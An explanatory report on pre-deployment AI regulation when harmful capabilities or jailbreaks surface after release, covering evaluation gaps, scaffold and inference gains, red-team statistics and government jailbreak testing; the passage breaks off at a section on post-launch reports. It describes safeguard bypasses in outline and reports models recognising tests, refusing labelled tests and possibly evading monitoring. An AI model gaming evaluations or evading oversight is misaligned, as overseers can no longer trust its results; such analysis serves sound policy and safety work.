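# Pre-deployment obligations for AI when harmful capabilities are discovered only after release

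## What can be known before and after a model is released

Pre-deployment obligations are legal duties that an AI developer must meet before it releases a model. The developer may have to test the model for dangerous capabilities, publish a plan for managing its risks, or hold the model back until its safeguards (the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help) reach some standard. These duties assume that someone can find out before release what the model can do and what people will do with it, but often they can find out only part of this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to switch off Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards, and the US government responded by imposing export controls, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

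### Who learns what, from training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a model into six stages, from data collection to monitoring and updating the released system. A rule-maker needs slightly different stages, based on who can observe the model.

A developer first trains a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months. It then refines the resulting base model with more targeted training so that the model follows instructions, works through problems and refuses certain requests. The developer knows what data it used and what safety problems came up during training. Outsiders usually do not, because companies keep most of this information to themselves, partly to protect trade secrets. But Bengio and colleagues note that even developers cannot always predict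 which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

Testing overlaps with training because developers alternate between the two until they are satisfied with the results. Staff run the model on standard sets of questions (benchmarks), and they and invited outsiders attack it the way a hostile user would (red-teaming). The developer learns a lot about how the model performs on tests, and the few outside testers with access learn some of this. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how a model performs on tests and how it performs in the world. In one study they report, researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them a little further) to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about the same on benchmarks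 as their more reliable counterparts.

The company's own staff can then use the model for real work before anyone else does. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview covers both an assessment of the model's behaviour before internal deployment and reports from pilot use. Regulators see very little of this stage unless a company chooses to show them. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how the company uses them. Regulators need this information to oversee internal use, but without oversight they cannot compel companies to provide it.

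This blind spot may well grow. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant called internal-only deployment a big risk factor "because there's just less information". Companies could voluntarily share more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes disclosures that include a few benchmark scores for internal models and a broad description of how much their abilities differ from those of public models.

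A limited release gives the model to a small group of customers or partners before a general release makes it available to everyone. At this stage the developer starts to learn about the model from its users. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that releasing models to subsets of users had been a key way of learning the limits of what the models could do, because users are inventive and keep exceeding developers' expectations. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to "a million people" before discovering some of its abilities. As long as people reach the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can observe what they discover.

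A model also keeps changing after release. The developer updates it, customers fine-tune it on their own data, and other companies connect it to search engines and code tools. Researchers sometimes express the resulting improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match them. Letting the model compute for longer on each request may also bring out unforeseen capabilities, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer sees almost none of these changes. The person who modified a copy may be the only one who knows what it can do, and the developer cannot recall it.

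### What comes to light late

Late discoveries differ in what people turn out to have been wrong about, and the right legal response differs with it.

Sometimes a model is released with a capability that nobody had drawn out. Elicitation is the effort to find out the most a model can do by prompting it, giving it tools or training it further. Testers have to stop at some point, and users continue after release. Anderljung and colleagues give the harmless example that language models solve problems much better when asked to reason step by step, which users discovered on models that were already finished. For a rule-maker, a hidden capability is probably the most awkward thing to discover late, because it undermines the decision about which rules apply. If the law attaches duties to models above some level of danger, the model was in the wrong category from the day of its release, and its close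 relatives may be too. Someone then has to redo the risk assessment, because blocking one prompt does not correct the category.

In other cases the developer knew about the capability and had restricted access to it, but someone got past the safeguard with a prompt known as a jailbreak. The developer may have assessed the capability correctly but overestimated the safeguard. That is usually easier to fix, provided the developer still controls the model. Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 bypass by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Rule-makers should therefore care somewhat more about how fast a developer can respond than about perfection at launch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic had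 an interest in saying so because it was protesting against the suspension, but Bengio and colleagues, who had no such stake, also conclude that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable. If that is right, a law requiring zero jailbreaks would amount to a ban on release.

Harm can also come from a use that nobody tested for, without any hidden capability or broken safeguard. In February 2019 the chip company NVIDIA made StyleGAN, a model designed to generate photorealistic human faces, freely available. Later that year, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, people discovered fake social media accounts with StyleGAN pictures on them. Such harm often depends on context that the developer never sees. For example, the same copywriting skill can be used for a company's internal newsletter or a propaganda campaign. More testing helps only a little, because testers can only test for uses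 that somebody has imagined. The businesses that deploy the model, or the victims, are likely to find out first, and a rule-maker who wants to hear from them needs a channel for incident reports more than better laboratory work.

Real cases do not always fit into one category. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after its release. Using Morse code was a way past a safeguard, but it worked because the model could handle Morse code, an ability that its safety training had apparently not accounted for.

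### Rules before harm, payment after it

An ex ante obligation is a legal duty that applies before harm occurs. Ex post liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has occurred, and a court usually decides it. Suppose an inspector has to approve a restaurant's kitchen before it opens, and a customer who later gets food poisoning can sue the owner. The inspector can catch a broken fridge before anyone eats there, but has to know what to look for and cannot catch bad shellfish that arrives three months later. The court has much better information, because the shellfish has already made somebody ill and the parties can investigate why. The fear of paying also gives the owner a reason to check deliveries that no inspector thought to list. But the customer has already been ill, and may get nothing if the owner has no money.

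Any duty set before an AI model is released rests on incomplete evidence. This is less of a problem in other branches of engineering, where a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate) traditionally starts from a full list of hazards. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), nobody can draw up such a list for AI, because developers discover new capabilities and risks only when they test a system in conditions close to real use.

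Courts can wait for evidence before assigning liability, but by then the harm may be irreversible. If a model helps somebody release a dangerous pathogen, damages won't undo the harm. Even for less severe harms, liability deters a developer less if it doubts that anyone will connect the harm to its model. Bengio and colleagues point out that many AI harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, which gives companies less reason to spend money on preventing them.

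The Centre for Future Generations proposes moving the duty earlier still, to before development. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, it calls testing before deployment necessary but not sufficient, citing the users who got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its launch. It wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop. This would also cover the risk that somebody steals a model before release, which release rules miss. But it would not help with the shortage of evidence, because before training there is no model to test and governments would have to rely on forecasts.

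### From the "unexpected capabilities problem" to the "evidence dilemma"

The 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues is an early statement of the whole problem. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined "frontier AI models" as highly capable general models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because many of the duties they proposed would apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous.

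The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" argues that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after deployment, which it calls the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, had improved quite suddenly. The paper acknowledges that other researchers disputed this pattern, but the rest of its argument doesn't depend on it. A general model might be good at so many tasks that no one can test them all, and people keep finding ways to get better performance from a finished model. They also keep finding new ways for it to fail. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, for example, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

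The white paper describes two further problems: preventing misuse of a released model is a continuing contest with people who adapt their attacks (the deployment safety problem), and models spread quickly (the proliferation problem). Each of the three problems makes the others worse. A developer cannot design a safeguard for a capability it does not know about, and by the time somebody finds the capability, copies of the model may be beyond the developer's control. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who had applied for access, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

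Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted duties to run through a model's whole life:

- Before release, developers would assess the risks and let outside experts scrutinise the model.
- Where an assessment found no severe risk but left notable uncertainty, they would limit who could receive the weights and monitor the model with particular care, perhaps for 12 months.
- After release, they would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and would keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw the model at short notice.

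In a survey the white paper cites, 97% of 51 experts agreed that leading laboratories should keep evaluating models for dangerous capabilities after deployment. The sample is small, but the idea was clearly not fringe even then. Liability got much less attention. In their summary of *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm) should complement regulation or could sometimes replace it. They also conceded that readers had good reason to be suspicious of a regulatory proposal with co-authors from the industry.

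In 2023 this was largely a forecast, since the authors did not think that the models then in use had capabilities that severe. The prediction about late discovery has held up well. In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to identify research priorities for AI safety. In the resulting document, Song and colleagues wrote that unexpected capabilities often come to light after deployment, and that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Chinese academics and government officials, so the finding is hard to attribute to one camp.

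Song and colleagues also discuss the "evidence dilemma", the International AI Safety Report's term for the position this leaves policymakers in. If they act early, they may entrench measures that turn out to be useless or harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed or find that it is too late to act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, describes the dilemma in almost the same terms. By then, some of the missing evidence had arrived. The report states that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and have gained unauthorised access to external databases. The dilemma remains because the models have also kept changing, and evidence about last year's model answers only some questions about this year's.

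Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, as an attempt to ease the dilemma by generating evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. This should help regulators learn what developers already know, but it helps much less with what developers have not discovered themselves. Bengio and colleagues are right to treat these as separate problems, since solving one would leave the other in place. A company can disclose all its test results without revealing a capability that its testers never drew out. Incident reports after release are probably a more useful source of evidence about such capabilities.

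## How models gain capabilities after release

People can get a released model to do things its developer never saw in testing, even if its parameters have not changed. In their position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call such improvements "non-model gains". They distinguish inference gain (more computation at the time of use), systems gain (better systems built around the model) and asset gain (access to restricted data or equipment). As these gains grow, a developer's tests before release become a less reliable guide to what users will later be able to do with the model.

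### More computation at the time of use

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processing more of them takes more computation. A user can use extra tokens on one long attempt, in which the model explores, checks its work and corrects mistakes, or on several shorter attempts in parallel. Anyone who pays for access to a model can do this, as can anyone who can rent the hardware to run an open-weight model. According to Goemans and colleagues, extra computation did little for earlier models, but reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) has made newer ones much better at using it.

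Giving a model more tokens is also fairly cheap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, far more than evaluators usually allow. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular in March 2026. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same absolute amount, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens raises it about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but adds 25 times as much cost.

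How much the extra tokens help depends heavily on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks:

- On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average.
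- On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points.
- On HealthBench, which tests clinical reasoning, the gain was only 0.3 points.
- On two software engineering benchmarks, it was about one point or less.

Performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the token limit increased from 1 million to 10 million, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The software results here look like a plateau, but evaluators already commonly allowed up to 7 million tokens on one benchmark and 16 million on the other. The FrontierMath figure is a rough guide because it is based on 12 problems and varied a lot between models. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct, whereas a real user would have to recognise the correct one. But they deliberately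 used simple techniques, so a determined user could probably do better.

Extra computation seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeds. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it did not. Extra computation may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), bigger budgets raised AI agents' success on offensive hacking challenges but brought no meaningful improvement for agents investigating attacks from security records.

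More computation at the time of use can also make up for less computation in training. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when run with a new inference technique. Somebody who cannot get past the safeguards of a proprietary model may therefore get a similar result from a weaker model that they can download. But under the model of scaling that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts, exponentially increasing computation at the time of use brings diminishing returns, much as it does in training.

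### Better systems built around the model

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A scaffold is software that makes the model more useful, for example by giving it tools, storing its notes, splitting a task into parts or passing information between copies of the model. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a previously unknown software vulnerability.

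Google develops its own models, but outsiders have also built systems that find vulnerabilities. They need expertise and enough computing power to test different designs, but they don't need to train a model. Once someone has published a working recipe, others can copy it for almost nothing. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on language models, such as customer service agents, add nothing dangerous. They are concerned about the minority of systems that can do things no earlier system could, and about hostile users such as the Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025.

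### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to say how large such improvements are, because five points on a mathematics test may represent much more progress than five points on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They used training compute, because models tend to get better fairly predictably as developers add more of it. For any post-training enhancement (a technique that someone applies after the initial training), they defined the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

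1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its performance without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the model's performance again. Call the new level p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model of the same family would have needed to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a model trained with 10 units of compute does as well with a calculator as a model trained with 50 units does without one. The calculator then has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on that test. A gain of 1 means an enhancement made no difference. The definition assumes that the developer makes the best use of the compute in every case.

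Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer's translation tool did not significantly improve its translation.

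They sorted the enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each, with their estimates of the gain and the cost.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Getting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
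| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing between solutions | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. At that price, 1% would cost $500,000, and the cheapest enhancements, which took less than 0.01%, would cost less than $5,000. Such a change would add very little to the total counted under a law that selects models by their training compute.

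These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because developers have since built tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their ordinary products. They were also rough. Researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their own technique does well, and a high gain can simply mean that extra training compute doesn't help much on a particular test. Davidson and colleagues found a smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning when they used newer models. They also suspected diminishing returns from combining enhancements, so multiplying the gains together would be a mistake. The measure fails when the unenhanced model cannot do a task at all, such as operating laboratory equipment. This is a serious gap for a regulator, since entirely new abilities are probably the most important to know about. Still, the finding that outsiders can improve a finished model a lot for very little money seems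 right.

The best-known recent example is from Poetiq, a company that builds scaffolds for other companies' models. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on it at $0.81 per task. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, verified that the same model scored 54% at $31 per task with Poetiq's open-source scaffold. The scaffold uses a refinement loop, in which the system proposes solutions, checks them against the examples and uses the feedback to try again. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call this kind of loop the defining theme of 2025.

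*Beyond raw intelligence* (TechTalks, 2025) reports that Google's own high-effort version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 45% at $77.16 per task. Poetiq, an outside company, therefore got a higher score from Google's model than Google had, for less than half the price. Poetiq reported a similar improvement on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the method was not specific to one model. But the method cost nearly forty times as much per task as plain Gemini 3 Pro, so some of the improvement was probably inference gain. ARC Prize adds that refinement loops need a way to check an answer, and that the underlying model must already contain knowledge of the subject. A loop like this would probably help more with writing an exploit, which either works or doesn't, than with a biological protocol that takes weeks to test.

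### Restricted data and equipment

A model may also become more capable when someone combines it with assets its developer lacks. Goemans and colleagues give the examples of classified data on enhanced pathogens, undisclosed software vulnerabilities, and a government's private range for practising cyberattacks. Only the holders of such assets, mostly governments, can produce this gain. There is no general figure for what it costs. The asset may have been very expensive to create, but an agency that already owns it could connect it to a model cheaply.

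Connecting a model to ordinary equipment can extend what it can do. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system in which researchers connected several copies of GPT-4 to laboratory hardware. The system searched the web, planned experiments, sent instructions to a liquid-handling robot and synthesised several substances.

There is hardly any evidence about how much a model gains from restricted assets. Goemans and colleagues argue that the gain could be large, citing Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised datasets can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. This support is weaker than it sounds. The figure probably comes from Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning was equivalent to 1,700 times as much training compute on one mathematics benchmark but only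 5 times as much on two others, and they wrote that some of these estimates seemed "implausibly high". The papers also weren't secret. Restricted data could plausibly make a model much more dangerous, but nobody outside the agencies concerned can currently say by how much.

### Why tests understate what a model can do

Testers miss many of these gains before release because they try far less than users later do, partly to keep tests affordable. AISI used to limit models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimated their "time horizon" in hacking, meaning the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, its estimate for the most advanced models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The longest task in its test suite was 12 hours as of May 2026, so the second figure is probably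 an extrapolation, but the increase is still very large.

A low token limit hides models' ability to do the hardest tasks first, because tasks that take humans longer also take models more tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. One exercise simulates an attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit hides more of what models can do with each generation. This may be less of a problem outside hacking. AISI mentions results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggesting that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

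Tests can also go wrong because the tester's tools are worse than the user's. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding agents, by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. When Epoch AI ran open-weight models through different hosting companies, some of the companies returned errors or cut-off answers, which lowered the scores. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. Hosting companies were worse at running newer models, which are the ones independent testers most want to evaluate quickly.

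A different problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports that in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11%.

Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a model's score, but METR found a case in which it probably would. METR added fake labels to some of the tasks it gave GPT-5. According to the passage of METR's report that Ivanov quotes on the forum LessWrong, the model was more likely to refuse a task labelled as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final output. If a tester counts refusals as failures, the model will look less capable in the area that a regulator is worried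 about.

*Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that researchers who examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any trace in its written reasoning. Bigger budgets and better scaffolds would not solve this, and reading the model's reasoning may not either. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" and wrote that a traditional evaluation before deployment cannot establish whether training is merely teaching models to evade monitoring, because this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR was mainly worried about how models are inclined to behave, not how capable they are. Much less is known about how much capability evaluations miss because models recognise tests than about how much they miss because of low token limits.

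### Does the base model still matter more?

Goemans and colleagues themselves raise the objection that all of this is secondary, because the underlying model limits what any scaffold or token budget can achieve. They concede that many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, ran on models at or near the frontier.

Recent evidence strongly supports the objection. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, within weeks of Poetiq's result. At its highest-effort setting, it scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 for $1.90 per task, according to the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. It almost matched Poetiq's 54% without an outside scaffold, at about a sixteenth of the price. AISI reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest hacking tasks, even with the old limit of 2.5 million tokens. The limit can therefore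 have hidden very little of what those two models could do on that set of tasks, although the tasks were too short to show how the models would do on longer ones.

But people can apply the same scaffold to the next model. By 25 December 2025, Poetiq had adapted its system to GPT-5.2 and reached 75% on the benchmark's public puzzles, for under $8 per task. That score was about 15 percentage points above the previous best, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In February 2026, Imbue, another company that works on scaffolds, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the public puzzles from 88.1% to 95.1% (Imbue, 2026). Imbue had achieved a larger gain with a weaker model, which had much more room for improvement.

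Goemans and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that even if only the newest models set the upper limit on capabilities, cheap enhancements let more people do dangerous things with the models they already have. They want to keep rules about models and add others for the systems and organisations that use them.

Better base models probably account for most of the progress at the frontier. But a pre-deployment obligation applies to a particular model, and its developer decides whether to release it based on what it could do when tested. If a scaffold takes that model past a danger threshold three months later, it doesn't help much that the next model would have passed the threshold anyway, because the first model is already in use with safeguards designed for a less capable system.

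### Which gains a developer could have foreseen

Inference gain is the easiest to foresee. A developer can plot a model's success rate against the number of tokens and see whether the curve was still rising when testing stopped, which is why Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting especially promising here. AISI is still developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but a developer can at least expect users to spend more than its testers did and tokens to get cheaper. Since AISI published its results in March 2026, it has been hard to argue that a large gain in hacking ability from a bigger budget was a surprise.

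Systems gain is only partly foreseeable. A developer should anticipate common tools, well-known prompting methods and any published scaffold that worked on its previous model. After November 2025, for example, anyone releasing a model that did fairly well on ARC-AGI-2 could have guessed that Poetiq or a similar group would soon raise its score. A developer can also expect further improvements from new scaffolds, but it cannot predict the design of one that nobody has invented yet, and past gains are a poor guide to how much the next one will add.

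Asset gain is the hardest to assess, because developers cannot test a model with data they aren't allowed to see. Goemans and colleagues think even the current size of this gain is difficult to estimate. A developer that works directly with a national security agency could ask the agency to run tests, but might learn little from the results about what another government could do with different assets.

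Some gains go unforeseen because nobody has looked for them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Most scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and the policies tended to concentrate on predefined categories such as biological weapons and hacking. These scores may understate the companies' efforts, because a policy can omit things a company does in practice. However, in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They consider the methods for doing so immature, particularly where a model's capabilities depend on prompts, tools and other software it interacts with.

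## Jailbreaks and harmful uses found after release

Safeguards can also turn out to be weaker than the developer thought, and how much that matters depends largely on the kind of jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, such as finding one type of software flaw, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Developers and government testers spend weeks looking for universal jailbreaks before a launch, but they learn much less from finding none than from finding one, because they may have missed one.

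### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose that each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with the same probability, p, and that the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one does not affect the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen nothing but failures want to know how large p could still be. By the usual convention, they reject any value of p under which such a run of failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

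(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3. If all n attempts fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 10,000 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. A rate that low can still mean many successes when a model has many users. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If one in a hundred of the first 100 million users tried once to break the safeguards, they would make a million attempts, and about 300 would succeed at a rate of 0.03%. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, so the test does not predict 300 successes, but it cannot rule them out. Testers would need three million failures in a row to lower the bound to one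 in a million, and no finite number of failures would lower it to zero.

Anthropic has one of the best results so far. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the US think tank CNAS, reports that in January 2026 the company's defences withstood 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak, although testers found narrower ones. By the rule of three, the success rate for universal jailbreaks was below about 15 in a million. This estimate is valid only if the attempts were independent, which they almost certainly weren't.

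Testers tend to repeat themselves. Ten thousand attempts may be variations on 50 ideas, and if all the variations on an idea fail together, the testers have made only 50 independent attempts. The bound is then 3/50, so up to 6% of new ideas might work. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so their thousandth attempt is more likely to work than their first. And they can use methods that did not exist at the time of the test. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic's result, AISI developed a new method of attack that, according to CNAS, made jailbreaks easier to find again.

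Sharing probably matters most. At a success rate of 0.03%, the first success takes about 3,300 attempts on average. If the person who finds it posts the method online, anyone who copies it may succeed nearly every time until the developer blocks it. There may be no successes for months and then thousands in a week, rather than a steady 300 per million attempts.

Some differences between tests and real attacks favour the developer, which can ban accounts that keep attempting attacks and fix a vulnerability once somebody has used it. So the 3/n bound is not always too optimistic. But it applies only to the attacks that testers tried, and a developer needs a further argument to extend it to other attacks.

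A score of zero against one known attack is weak evidence that a model is secure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 GPU hours. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI made further fixes. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make them slow and laborious to find.

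### How long experts need

Effort is something that testers can measure. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced systems, and it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had attacked, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). But the time its experts needed varied enormously:

- For two models released six months apart, a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the older model, using a publicly known weakness, and over seven hours on the newer one, where the experts had to develop a new attack.
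- On a single model, a universal jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request.
- An open-weight model took about 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended proprietary one.

More capable models were not much harder to break. When AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The main factor was how much effort the company had put into its defences. This is fairly good news for rule-makers, because a law can require that effort.

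These times are for experts, and AISI expects novices to need far longer. The tests behind the seven-hour figure measured how often the model complied, but did not check whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

In 2026 attention shifted to hacking, where safeguards have been harder to build because defenders ask for much the same help as attackers. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

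AISI got similar results with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI says it had worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak by launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Unlike a criminal, the testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the reasoning of the system that monitored the model, and saw immediately how it had classified each request. An outsider would probably need much longer than a few hours. But a model stays on the market for months, and there are many more outsiders than AISI has staff.

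The evidence on Fable 5 is harder to interpret. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that AISI, the US government and several private organisations had helped to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. But according to CNAS, the model's system card reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. These accounts can both be true if AISI's jailbreak did not unblock enough different behaviours to count as universal. In that case, the lack of a universal jailbreak is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker who wants only one kind of help does not need one.

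Defences have continued to improve. On OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the model's refusals. Other safeguards should catch some of the remaining requests, but they won't catch everything. For GPT-5.6, the monitoring system flagged 94.8% of risky biology cases and 80.6% of risky hacking cases in a deliberately difficult test set.

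### Reports from the first days after a launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by that Friday two very different claims to have broken its safeguards were circulating.

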